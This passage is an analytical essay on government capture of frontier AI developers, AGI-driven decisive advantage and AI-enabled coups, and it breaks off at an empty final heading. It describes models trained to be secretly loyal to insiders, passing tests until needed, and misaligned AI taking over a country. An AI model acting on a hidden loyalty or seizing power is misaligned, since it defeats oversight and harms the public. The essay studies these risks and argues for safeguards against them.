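# Whether AI developers can resist government capture

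## What government capture of an AI developer means

A few private companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. The best known are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Businesses use these systems to write software and handle documents, and armed forces and intelligence services want them too. Governments have long controlled technologies on which their security depends, especially nuclear weapons, and a number of politicians and company heads now expect them to take some kind of control over AI. Whether a company could prevent that depends partly on the law and partly on its money, its staff and its leaders' willingness to resist.

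An AI developer makes *models*. Engineers train a model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through a program that adjusts billions of numbers, little by little, until the output becomes useful. The resulting numbers are the *model weights*, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains models at or near the highest capability of its time. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a 2026 essay by jhallard, a former technical worker at one of these companies, counts three or four of them. Several hope to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. The subject attracts so much worry because some writers argue that the first to control AGI could dominate everyone else.

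*Government capture* of an AI developer occurs when a state, or a faction holding state office, gains effective control over what the developer builds, who may use it and for what. Officials can have this control without owning any shares if they decide which customers the company may serve and which requests its model must answer. Owning shares does not by itself give a state control, since a treasury could hold 5% of the company and have no vote.

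Ordinary regulation also falls short of capture. A law that requires every developer to test its models for dangerous capabilities limits a company's choices, but its managers still make the remaining decisions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has described a roughly similar arrangement, the open global investment model, in which private ventures open to international investors develop AGI under a regulatory framework that the government defines. Anyone who favours this model has a reason to resist nationalisation. But regulation gradually becomes capture as its rules get more detailed, and especially as officials gain discretion over one named company.

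### The opposite of regulatory capture

The more familiar phrase, *regulatory capture*, describes influence running the other way, from an industry to the agency that supervises it. Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (2026), adopt a definition on which capture occurs when agencies consistently choose the policies that the regulated companies prefer. They read 100 news articles on AI policy and marked 249 instances of tactics that can bring this about, among them lobbying, officials who move into industry jobs, and loose readings of existing law. (They do not claim to have measured how much capture there is.)

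The two kinds of capture can occur in a single transaction. A government that buys shares in a developer may use them to steer the company, but it may also go easy on the company, because a fine or an antitrust case would now cost the treasury money. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, worries mostly about leniency, and argues that a state cannot credibly be shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority at once unless those roles are firmly separated. When OpenAI floated the idea of a government stake in itself, Axios pointed out in *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) that the government would then have its own interest in whether to limit the release of an OpenAI model. That interest could make officials either more permissive or more inclined to interfere.

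### Degrees of control

A government has many ways to influence a developer short of taking it over. From weakest to strongest they are roughly these:

1. **Purchasing power.** The government is a large customer, and the company shapes its products to keep the business.
2. **Contract terms.** The government makes a sale conditional on changes to the company's *usage policy*, the terms in which a developer says what customers may not do with its model.
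3. **Licences and export permits.** The company needs official permission to train, release or sell a model abroad, and officials can withhold it.
4. **Ownership stakes.** The state holds shares, sometimes with votes, board seats or a veto.
5. **Compulsory orders.** Officials direct the company to supply something, or to serve the state before its other customers, whether or not it wants to.
6. **Seizure of weights and computers.** The state takes a copy of the model, the machines that run it, or both.
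7. **Nationalisation.** Ownership or control of the whole company passes to the state.

Writers on the subject use "nationalisation" loosely. Kalash says it usually starts with equity stakes, subsidies, procurement, export controls and the allocation of computing power, and concludes that the nationalisation of AI has already begun. The free-market R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes a "hard" form, outright ownership, from a "soft" form, stakes and partnerships, and opposes both. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026) objects to such broad use of the term. Its example is Maven, an American military AI project in which the state supplied money and light oversight and left companies free to do the development. Calling that nationalisation would leave no word for cases in which the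 state does take over, so the term is better kept for the seventh item on the list.

The order of the list is only approximate, and ownership stakes are the hardest item to place. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimates that the Trump administration holds stakes in about 20 private companies (Fortune, 2026). According to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026), the government often received the shares in return for federal money that had originally come with no ownership attached. The largest of the well-known stakes is roughly 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel. Talks about a 5 per cent stake in OpenAI were at a very early stage in the summer of 2026, according to a Financial Times report relayed by CTV News.

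A government's control over a company depends more on the rights attached to its stake than on the stake's size. Kalash would put any public holding in a fund separate from the ministries that regulate or buy AI, and would cap or suspend its votes. *No One Can Control the Future* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, attacks a very different proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders. By its account, the largest AI companies would pay a one-time tax of 50 per cent in shares, and the government would receive votes, board seats and the power to block decisions it considered harmful to citizens. The article also mentions the "golden share" in the steelmaker U.S. Steel, which gave Washington unusual power over the company's operations. This special kind of share can let its holder block a company's actions while owning almost none of the company.

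Compulsory orders vary as widely. The main American statute authorising them is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president give government orders priority and direct industrial supply for national defence. President Biden relied on it in a 2023 executive order, as The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* recounts. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies, and it has legal force only where the Constitution or a statute supplies it. Biden's order required companies training large models to give the government their safety test results, and the next administration revoked it. Such a requirement is an inconvenience, but demanding that a company retrain its model to do what it now refuses to do would be an attempt at capture, even if officials cited the same statute.

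A government might also get most of the effect of nationalisation without taking ownership of any company. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers a state that concentrates AGI development in a single project under its own control. If the project took the whole supply of advanced computing hardware, private companies could no longer train frontier models, although shareholders would still own the companies.

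### What there is to capture

A government might want four things from a frontier developer: the weights of its existing models, its computing hardware, its staff, and its ability to train the next model. The last depends on the other three but requires more than those three, and it is the hardest to take.

Model weights are the easiest part of an AI developer for a government to take, because copying them is quick and the copy works as well as the original. But the government would still need data centres to run the model for more than a few users. The copy also keeps the behaviour the developer trained into it, including refusals. Further training can change that behaviour, but it takes people who know how to do it without damaging the rest of the model. jhallard calls a seized model a depreciating asset, and reckons that within a quarter it would no longer be the best available and that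 within a year it might lag behind what capable hobbyists run on their own machines.

To stay at the frontier, the government would have to train successor models, and jhallard's account of life inside the companies suggests there is no reliable recipe for doing so. Teams bet on experimental results they cannot fully explain, and much of what they know about making a training run succeed is tacit. Officials cannot seize this knowledge because it is in the teams' heads and their habits of working together. The researchers who matter most are few, can move to a competitor at will, and are often rich enough to resign on principle. Meta is jhallard's evidence that money alone does not solve the problem. It hired leading researchers from its rivals with pay packages in the tens of millions of dollars, but in early 2026 it had still not regained a place beside the top American developers. A developer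 that loses its customers after a takeover also loses some of its capacity to improve, because customers' use of a product yields data for training the next version and revenue for more hardware.

From these premises, jhallard constructs a scenario in which the government demands first access to a model, then changes to it, and then seats on the board. Senior staff leave, investors retreat, and the state ends up in control of a company that has fallen behind. This is a thought experiment by someone with inside knowledge, and jhallard says the specifics are invented. Nobody has yet tried what it describes, and it has two weak points.

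A government may not need the most advanced models. jhallard concedes that reliability matters more than the latest capability for some military purposes, and an official who wants a model to sift intercepted messages may find last year's model good enough.

The other weakness, which jhallard also raises, is that the staff's leverage comes from being irreplaceable, and their employers are working hard to automate research. A company that depends on 200 such people breaks under pressure, but one that depends on 15 executives supervising automated research looks more like a defence contractor, which governments have decades of experience in managing. If automation reaches AGI, the argument about depreciating weights fails altogether, because a copy of the AGI could, by definition, do most of the work of the researchers who walked out, including work on its own successor, provided that the government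 had the hardware.

Hardware, already the most expensive asset, may therefore become the decisive one as staff become less important. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that if the cost of computing clusters and training runs grows to tens and hundreds of billions of dollars, only large technology companies, national governments or a joint project of allied states will be able to build advanced AI. In that case, researchers who resigned from a captured developer could not start again on their own and would have to join another organization of that scale.

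### What resistance needs

To resist government capture, a developer needs a legal right to refuse, the will to use it, and the capacity to hold out while the dispute lasts.

The right may come from a contract, a statute or a constitution, but it matters only if a court will enforce it. jhallard assumes that a sufficiently motivated government will eventually overcome legal obstacles by rewriting the rules or invoking emergency powers. That assumption is reasonable over a decade but poor over six months, because changing the law in a democracy usually requires votes held publicly in a legislature. An official who lacks those votes must work within existing law.

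A company may not want to resist capture, though discussions of the subject tend to assume that it does. OpenAI itself proposed the government stake, which its leaders present as a way for the public to share in the gains from AI. Kalash suggests a further motive: a small public holding could serve as political insurance, cheaper than punitive regulation or a forced break-up. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, although he did not think this likely on the current course. Legal rights do not prevent capture if managers would rather make a deal. Employees may be willing to resist when their managers are not, but they cannot exercise the company's legal rights, and mostly they can only leave.

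For their size, frontier developers look weakest in capacity. According to jhallard, they are valued at around 25 times revenue, are far from profitable, and have signed contracts for computing power worth billions or tens of billions of dollars, expecting new investment to keep arriving. A public fight with the executive branch can frighten investors long before any judge rules. The company might then win its case but still need a rescue, and the government could ask for board seats in return. Big technology companies with other income, such as Google, should be able to hold out longer, though they also have more government business to lose.

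Even a developer with all three protects only itself. A *substitute supplier* is another developer able and willing to provide what the first one refused. If a substitute supplier accepts the government's terms, the first developer stays independent, but the use it objected to goes ahead anyway.

### Lawful control and control by a faction

The definition of government capture above applies regardless of who does the capturing and whether they are entitled to. This is deliberate, because capture works in nearly the same way even in cases that differ greatly in merit.

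Lawful democratic control is at one extreme. An elected legislature passes a statute that puts frontier AI under public direction, officials apply it, courts review their actions, and voters can end the arrangement. There is a serious case for something like this, and people hostile to the companies are not the only ones who make it. OpenAI's policy paper, *A blueprint for a federal framework*, says that decisions about frontier risks belong to representative government and that private companies should not make them alone. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) goes beyond regulation and suggests that centralised development may be crucial for the state to keep its monopoly on violence, given how much power advanced AI could give others.

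At the other extreme, a group that already holds office uses AI to escape the limits on that office. For example, a president who has lost an election might order a developer to run the surveillance and automated weapons he plans to use to stay in power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls a seizure of power by those already in office a "self-coup", and lists it beside power grabs by foreign enemies and by people inside the companies that build military AI. It explains that a dictator has always needed a coalition of supporters to administer the state and prevent uprisings, and those supporters could desert him. If AI that obeyed his commands did their work, he would no longer need them. The developer might then be one of the last organisations able to refuse him.

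Whatever lets a developer refuse the president in this example, such as its lawyers, cash reserves and sole possession of the weights, works equally well against the legislature in the earlier one. No one can design these defences to yield only to a lawful government, because a faction in office uses the same letterhead and cites the same statutes. Whether an order is lawful is usually what is in dispute, and the company must respond before a court has decided. If its managers rely on their own judgement, they hold an unelected veto over elected officials, but if they comply with every order that looks official, they will also comply with orders that are part of a self-coup.

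A developer could soften the dilemma by promising to refuse only until a court rules, and then to obey the ruling. That is probably the most defensible policy in ordinary times. But it relies on independent judges and an executive that respects their decisions, and a faction determined to keep power would have good reason to attack the courts before it turned to the AI companies.

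## The argument that the first to control AGI could dominate everyone else

A self-coup of the kind just described works only if AI can do the jobs of the people who might otherwise desert the president. Several writers go further, and argue that whoever first controls AGI could overpower every rival at home and abroad. If they are right, a government would pay almost any price for control of a frontier developer, and the developer's power to refuse would matter to people who have never heard of it. The argument has four premises:

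1. AGI can replace the workers, officials and soldiers whose cooperation rulers now need.
2. AGI speeds up AI research, so a developer that is ahead gets further ahead.
3. A lead in AI turns into military and economic superiority.
4. Only a few people hold the controls of the most capable systems.

The argument that a few people, perhaps only one, could dominate everyone else conflates two kinds of domination. A government needs a growing lead in AI that it can turn into weapons and wealth to dominate other countries. Dominating its own citizens mainly requires AI that replaces their cooperation and a small group giving the orders, so a government in second or third place in AI could still do without its own soldiers.

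### From Good to the founders of OpenAI

The premise about speed is the oldest. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He was writing about humanity as a whole, and in that passage he does not consider who would own the machine.

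Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) used the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead large enough to let its holder overcome all rivals. Bostrom argued that whether the leading project gains one depends on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this takes days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before a second has properly begun. If it takes decades, several projects will have time to catch up, and if it takes months or a few years, he thought either outcome was possible. He also expected governments to notice the stakes and try to nationalise any project on their territory that seemed close to success.

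In an online reading group's discussion of the book, opened by *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), one estimate was that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that even this would give the team only a modest share of world output, and that a thousandfold gain would leave it smaller than the world's armed forces. A 10,000-fold gain on a billion dollars is 10 trillion dollars. A developer that spends 50 billion dollars a year would need only a 200-fold gain to reach the same level, so the estimate has become less reassuring with time.

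Christiano's other objection was that AI is better suited to production than to war, which needs large investments in personnel and equipment. He therefore thought a firm that came to dominate the economy was more likely to have its assets seized by force than to seize other people's. On this view, a company that builds AGI is unlikely to use it to dominate others, because a state with an army would take it first.

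OpenAI's founders were arguing about the same danger in 2017, when the company was a small non-profit laboratory. Elon Musk, then its co-chair, was negotiating to become chief executive of a planned for-profit company and to have initial control of it. Two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, wrote to him that the proposed structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They added that Musk feared Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create such a dictatorship, and that they shared this fear. Musk had described his control as temporary and had proposed a board that would grow to 12 or 16 members. The emails became public through his lawsuit against the company. OpenAI (2024) published a selection that suited its side of the case, but ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals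 internal turmoil* quotes the same passage about control.

In July 2017, according to emails published by OpenAI, Musk forwarded an article on China's AI plans and commented that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain what OpenAI developed. Brockman agreed, and sketched a path for the organisation from non-profit to for-profit to "Government project (when: ??)". In the September email, he and Sutskever rejected Musk's suggestion that their ability to leave was their greatest power, arguing that a company truly on track to AGI would matter much more than any individual in it. This is an early version of the worry that researchers lose their leverage as a project nears success. The emails are poor evidence that AGI would make anyone a dictator, but they show that people who went on to build frontier models thought the danger real enough to risk losing their main funder over it.

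### From a technical lead to a military one

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the fullest case for the military premise in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he published in 2024. Its chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* covers the race between the United States and China. He writes mostly about *superintelligence*, meaning AI far more capable than the best human experts. He argues that a country with superintelligence would have billions of automated scientists and engineers working day and night, and could complete decades of military research in a few years. Robots would then build the weapons. He also thinks economic growth of tens of per cent a year is plausible, so the leader would outproduce everyone else within a decade at most.

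Aschenbrenner's main historical comparison is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and had dug in, but the American-led coalition had a technological lead of perhaps 20 or 30 years in guided munitions, stealth aircraft, sensors and tank sights. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give a comparable military advantage, and that a lead of months might be enough if progress became very fast. He expects that the leader could even disarm a nuclear power by finding its submarines with better sensors, destroying its launchers with swarms of tiny drones, and shooting down any remaining missiles.

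The comparison does not fully support his argument. In 1991 the coalition already had its weapons and crews trained to use them, and its aircraft had bombed the Iraqi army for more than five weeks before the ground attack. A country that had just developed superintelligence would at first have only designs for new weapons. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons. A nuclear power can destroy dozens of cities with a single surviving submarine, so an attacker would have to be nearly certain of finding every one. Defeating an army also does not give the victor control of the country. In 2003 the United States, with an even larger technological lead, beat the Iraqi army in a few weeks and then fought insurgents for years. To dominate a defeated population, the victor needs people or machines that can police it.

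The United States once had a four-year lead in a weapon that some people thought decisive. It tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union did not test one until August 1949. JoshuaFox, a member of KatjaGrace's reading group, suggested that the Americans could have dominated the world then if they had been willing to bomb Soviet cities. Another member, Lumifer, doubted it, since the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. KatjaGrace pointed out that even if the United States could have done it, no small group inside the project could have done it alone. Using the bomb required aircrews, officials and the support of a country at war. AGI would be more dangerous in this respect if it could replace these people.

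Governments have reason to act on the argument before anyone knows whether it is true. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. A forum post, *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, treats Aschenbrenner's "decisive economic and military advantage" as Bostrom's concept under another name. It also argues that those who urge America to race either assume American values are superior or do not care what would be good for other countries. Aschenbrenner denies assuming that American values are superior. He writes that he does not know which values are right, and wants democracies to win because they can correct their errors. But resistance from outside is one of the things that lead governments to correct their errors, and a coalition that no outsider could resist would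 have lost it.

### How AI could replace a ruler's supporters

A coup can fail because the people it depends on refuse to take part. The Soviet defence minister and the head of the KGB were among the men who tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, but their attempt collapsed in three days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. An *AI-enabled coup* is a seizure or illegitimate extension of power in which AI does the work that would otherwise need many people's cooperation. *AI-enabled coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), describes three ways in which advanced AI increases the danger of such a coup.

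The first method is for the head of an institution to replace its staff with AI systems loyal to him personally. This could happen gradually and for ordinary reasons. An army buys autonomous vehicles because they are cheaper than crews and spare soldiers' lives, and a ministry automates its case officers because the queues are long. The vendors build the systems to obey whoever is at the top of the chain of command, as soldiers and civil servants are supposed to. The difference appears only when he gives an unlawful order, which a soldier may refuse but an AI system trained simply to obey will carry out. Heads of government and military commanders are best placed to use this method because they already have the authority to decide what the institution buys and whom it answers to.

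A second route is for people inside an AI project to train a model that is secretly loyal to them and behaves normally, both in testing and in use, until they need it. Military robots with such a loyalty could pass security checks, enter the armed forces of an unsuspecting state, and then carry out a coup. If AI systems do most of the work of training their successors, they could pass the loyalty on, and fewer people would be able to notice it. Developers' staff are the most obvious people to try this, but officials who had captured a developer would have the same opportunity, and might find it easier because they could classify the work and decide who was allowed to inspect it.

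The remaining danger is that a few senior people in a company or government might have AI with superhuman abilities in weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion and cyberattack before anyone else does. They could run thousands of copies of a model to identify officials they could win over, break into opponents' communications, and design weapons nobody has prepared for. This could help them gain influence gradually, through steps that each look legal, until they were strong enough to ignore the law.

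Only exclusive access depends on being ahead. A president who wants obedient robot soldiers can use competent ones against his own citizens even if another country has better ones. If the leading developer refuses to supply them, he can turn to one that is six months behind, provided its models are good enough. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore recommend measures that spread access and oversight among several parties. They want developers to enforce rules against misuse and audit models for secret loyalties, and they want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. They also want AI that will not help with a coup.

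Aschenbrenner describes a similar outcome from a foreign policy perspective. Situational Awareness describes a dictator with millions of robotic police, near-perfect lie detection, and AI systems that assess every citizen for signs of dissent. He argues that such a dictatorship could become permanent. He has China's rulers in mind, but his reasoning depends on who controls these systems and would apply equally to an American leader who escaped the limits on his office.

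### The arithmetic of a lead

Suppose two developers make the same progress in AI, but one is always four months behind. Whether that gap matters depends on how much AI capabilities improve in four months.

If capability doubles at regular intervals and the follower's lag stays fixed, the ratio between the leader's capability and the follower's stays constant. With a lag of L and a doubling time of D, the leader is always 2^(L/D) times as capable as the follower. If the lag and the doubling time are both four months, the ratio is 2. With the same doubling time, a lag of a year would give a ratio of 8.

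Now suppose that AI does the research, so that the rate of growth itself rises with capability. The simplest version makes capability x grow in proportion to its own square:

dx/dt = kx²

The solution is x = 1/(k(T − t)), where k is a constant and T is a date at which the formula gives an infinite value. A follower with lag L is at time t where the leader was at t − L. Dividing one by the other gives

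ratio = (T − t + L)/(T − t)

and the constant k drops out. With a lag of four months the results are these:

| Time left before T | Leader's capability divided by follower's | Time needed for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.17 | 12 months |
| 12 months | 1.33 | 6 months |
| 4 months | 2 | 2 months |
| 1 month | 5 | 2 weeks |

The lag is four months in every row, but it hardly matters until late in the period, when it quickly becomes very important. This is why Bostrom and Aschenbrenner can take leads of months seriously even though such leads have made little difference so far.

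The calculation is only an illustration. No real quantity becomes infinite, and growth would run into limits of hardware, electricity or knowledge well before T. The follower would start to catch up when the leader reached such a limit, so the leader would have only a limited time to use its advantage. The formula is also unsuitable for forecasting. Each doubling takes half the remaining time before T, so a doubling time of four months would imply that T was eight months away.

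The argument depends on the percentage growth rate rising as capability rises. If growth is only proportional to capability, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's stays constant. If each improvement makes the next one harder to find, and growth is slower than proportional, the ratio falls towards 1. If capability grows in a straight line from zero, for example, the ratio for a follower four months behind is 1.11 after 40 months and keeps falling. KatjaGrace asked her reading group why intelligence should behave differently from money, which people also invest to get more of but which grows fairly steadily. One member replied that modern economic growth looks steady to people living through it but would seem explosive to anyone from a premodern society. That is a fair point, but it shows only that growth rates can rise over centuries.

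The fixed lag is also an assumption, and the lag could shrink or grow. A rival that stole the leader's weights would almost eliminate it immediately, and Situational Awareness argued in 2024 that American developers' security was so poor that China could steal them. A leader could lengthen the lag by keeping its best model for its own research instead of selling it, because followers learn a good deal from using the leader's products and reading its published research. A government could also lengthen the lag by taking over a developer and classifying its work.

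The ratio x compares the capabilities of two AI systems. A system twice as capable as another on some scale does not necessarily give its owner twice the military power. We can draw conclusions about power from the ratio only if the premise that a technical lead produces a military one is also true.

### What leads have looked like so far

OpenAI's early history shows that a lead in AI can be lost. In January 2018 Musk told his colleagues that the company was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". That December, in an email that OpenAI has since released, he put its chance of being relevant at zero unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. OpenAI went on to create a for-profit arm and raise a great deal of outside money, and when it released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google seemed far behind. By Aschenbrenner's account, Google took about a year and a half to mount a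 serious challenge.

Countries have caught up quickly as well. Aschenbrenner judged in 2024 that the best Chinese models were at most comparable with those of second-tier American labs, though he expected China to compete by building more power stations and stealing algorithms. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and published its weights. On published tests R1 came close to o1, a similar model that OpenAI had first shown the previous September. The lag was about four months, counting only what the two companies had chosen to release.

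jhallard still counted three or four developers at the frontier in 2026, and Meta's failure to rejoin them suggests that entering the group is harder than changing places within it. So the evidence favours several close competitors over a single dominant one. Yet this tells us little about whether the lead will widen later. The table above gives a ratio of 1.17 two years before T, and nobody could tell this from an ordinary lead of the kind companies have had for years.

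A better test is whether the time capability takes to double keeps shrinking. Under steady exponential growth the doubling time stays constant, while under the accelerating formula each doubling takes half as long as the last. To show feedback, observers would have to see the doubling time fall repeatedly and find that AI's own contribution to research was the cause. A single fall could also come from a new training method or a surge of investment.

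Reports that AI does much of a developer's work are weaker evidence of faster research than they appear, because the remaining work still takes time. If AI did 80 per cent of the work of a research project instantly and the rest took as long as before, the project would run five times as fast. At 95 per cent, the limit is 20 times. In AI research, the remaining work includes waiting for large training runs, which adding programmers does not shorten. A company whose models write nearly all its code may therefore speed up its research only modestly. But the limit rises steeply as the remaining share shrinks, so the speedup could become large once AI also chooses the experiments and learns to need fewer of them.

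Predictions of when advanced AI will arrive have a bad record. Good thought it more probable than not that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. In July 2017 an email to Musk from OpenAI's founders expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years and suggested that AGI could be built with less than $10 billion of hardware. These mistakes are a good reason to distrust anyone who derives an urgent need for government control from a particular date, but they do not refute the mechanism, which might just start later.

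### Factories, habits and physical limits

Many economists and computer scientists doubt that a technical lead, however large, quickly turns into power. People first have to turn an invention into useful products, and organisations then have to change how they work to use them. American factories could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but most of the gain in productivity came in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their plants to give each machine its own motor. Weapons take longer than most products. A missile interceptor designed by a superintelligence would still need ore, machine tools, test flights and a place in military plans. Chip factories and power stations also take years to build, so a rival would have time to see the danger and respond.

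Aschenbrenner concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much such frictions would slow things down, but argues that a decisive advantage does not require miracles. He says that robots that build robots would shorten the delays, and that some weapons need no factory. His main example is superhuman hacking, which a state could use as soon as it had the model and the computers to run it. This is the best part of his reply, though a state that crippled an enemy's networks would still not have occupied its territory.

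Slow adoption gives a country's own citizens less protection. Reading intercepted messages, assigning risk scores to citizens and drafting legal justifications already involve only text and data, so a ministry could automate this work without building anything except a data centre. A government can also waive its own procurement rules. Replacing soldiers and police would take much longer because it requires robots that can climb stairs and hold a street. For some years, a would-be autocrat might have automated surveillance but still depend on people to carry out arrests.

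### Sabotage by rivals

A state that feared permanent defeat might act before the leader could finish building AGI. Some strategists expect a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, modelled on the mutual assured destruction that restrained nuclear powers in the Cold War. If one state tried to gain sole dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and bombing data centres as a last resort. Because every government knows its rivals can do this, none would try. Proponents claim that AI powers already deter each other this way, because large AI projects are easy to damage.

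The threat works only if rivals can see that a project is close to success and can stop it without starting a nuclear war, and both are doubtful. Satellite images can reveal a data centre but not what researchers have discovered about how to use it. If progress became as fast as in the last rows of the table, a rival might learn of the danger in the same month that it became too late to act. The leader could also disperse its computers or put them underground. Aschenbrenner similarly doubts that a treaty would hold, because each side would be tempted to break out of it and afraid that the other would do so first.

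Foreign sabotage would also push governments to take control of AI developers. A company cannot defend a data centre against a great power's intelligence services, let alone its missiles, so it would have to accept government protection, with guards, security clearances for its staff and secrecy about its work. Deterrence among states also does not protect citizens whose own government uses AI against them. Foreign powers may not care, as long as the new regime does not threaten them.

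### Several developers close together

One objection is that no project would dominate if progress were spread among many. Kokotajlo (2019) sets out this view in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* before disputing it. According to this objection, sudden jumps in technology are very rare, and one project is unlikely to out-invent the rest of the world combined. The Industrial Revolution is a better model, because growth was continuous and factions traded or stole one another's inventions. Any front-runner would have only slightly weaker competitors, who would unite against it.

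KatjaGrace noted that until AI does most of the work of improving itself, most of the improvement in any one project comes from outside it, so the rest of the world must be advancing at a similar rate. But a further argument from KatjaGrace's reading group is that competitors do not combine against a leader as readily as this objection requires. The second to tenth most powerful countries could together defeat the most powerful one, but they rarely try, because they distrust one another and some of them prefer the leader's protection. Two or three blocs of similar strength are more likely than a general alliance against the leader. Even Christiano, whose work people often cite in favour of gradual progress, allowed that if the ability to do AI research suddenly became the most valuable resource in the world, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources could end up with 90 per cent.

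A balance of power among AI developers does not protect them from the government that makes their laws. Even if three American companies are strong enough to keep one another from dominating the market, they cannot keep a president from dominating all three. Their competition may help the president, since each company knows that another will take any contract it turns down. Developers in one country can check the state only if enough of them refuse the same demand at the same time. Developers in several countries are harder to capture together, but their governments may then race one another for AGI, and officials usually cite such a race as the reason for taking control.

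### AI that does not obey its owner

The argument assumes that the person operating an AGI can control it. Good made this a condition in 1966, and researchers still do not know how to guarantee it. They call a system *misaligned* if it pursues aims that its developers did not intend. A misaligned system capable of taking over a country might do so for its own purposes.

A commenter in a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that the dangers of a coup and of misaligned AI reinforce each other. Someone who attempts a coup with AI has to trust it with the means of seizing power, and cannot easily have people oversee it, because the aim is to do without human accomplices. The plotter therefore removes the safeguards that might have caught a misaligned system. The commenter adds that if the AI took over the country and then handed power to the plotter, this would at least be evidence that it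 was aligned with him.

This objection gives the would-be ruler more reason to doubt his plan than it gives other people to feel safe. If the AI betrays him, everyone else is still under the control of something they did not choose and cannot remove. The risk of betrayal might deter a cautious leader, who would see that he was risking his own life as well as the country. But by then he would probably have spent years giving orders to AI systems that carried them out, and he could easily take that record as proof that they would always obey.

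## Whether a government or a company is the safer holder of that power

If an AGI does obey its owner, much depends on whether that owner is a company, meaning a chief executive and a board, or a government. People who disagree about which is safer mostly disagree about which one others could still stop.

### The case for the state

American voters can remove a president, but they have no say over who runs OpenAI or Anthropic. Senator Bernie Sanders rests his case on this difference in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, a June 2026 newspaper article. He argues that AI will change everyone's work, health care and schooling, so a handful of billionaires should not decide its future "with virtually no democratic input". He also argues from property, saying that the companies trained their models on the writing, art and code of millions of people, mostly without asking or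 paying them. If that argument succeeds, it entitles those people to money, but only the argument from democracy gives the public a right to decide how companies use their models.

That argument is strongest when applied to military force. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner points out that democracies put elected governments in command of their armies, and he expects superintelligence to be, at least at first, the most powerful weapon. He asks readers to imagine Elon Musk with final command of the nuclear arsenal. He also doesn't think a company's own rules would restrain its chief executive, since the special governance structures of AI developers "collapsed the first time they were tested". He presumably means OpenAI, whose non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was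 back and most of the board was leaving.

The same reasoning applies to decisions much smaller than a coup. Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, objected in 2026 that Anthropic was claiming a veto over military operations. The objection has some force, because whether a drone may choose its own targets is a question about how a country fights, and nobody elected the executives who write usage policies. But refusing to supply something is different from giving orders. If another developer will sell the army what it wants, the first has only withheld its own product. A refusal amounts to a veto when no other developer will supply a substitute, so the objection becomes stronger as the number of frontier developers falls.

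Governments may also be better at guarding AGI against thieves. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that Chinese agents have almost certainly penetrated every American frontier developer. Aschenbrenner doubts that any private company could protect its model weights once stealing them became Chinese intelligence's top priority. Protection would take extreme vetting and constant monitoring of researchers, work in sealed rooms, limits on their freedom to leave, and physical security for the data centres. Few employers could impose all this without the state's help. The state's own record is mixed, though. The US Army ran the Manhattan Project behind fences and censored its scientists' mail, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs still gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb.

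Another weakness of companies as guardians is that they owe money. Anthropic warns investors in its draft prospectus that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks to humanity, according to an October 2026 article on the progressive news site Common Dreams, which draws on Reuters reporting. The article adds that the company has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80 per cent of it under contracts it cannot cancel. Anthropic would therefore owe about $414 billion even if it stopped training models because they had become dangerous. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for slower progress, but a company with these obligations could not slow down alone for long.

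### Why the state may be the more dangerous holder

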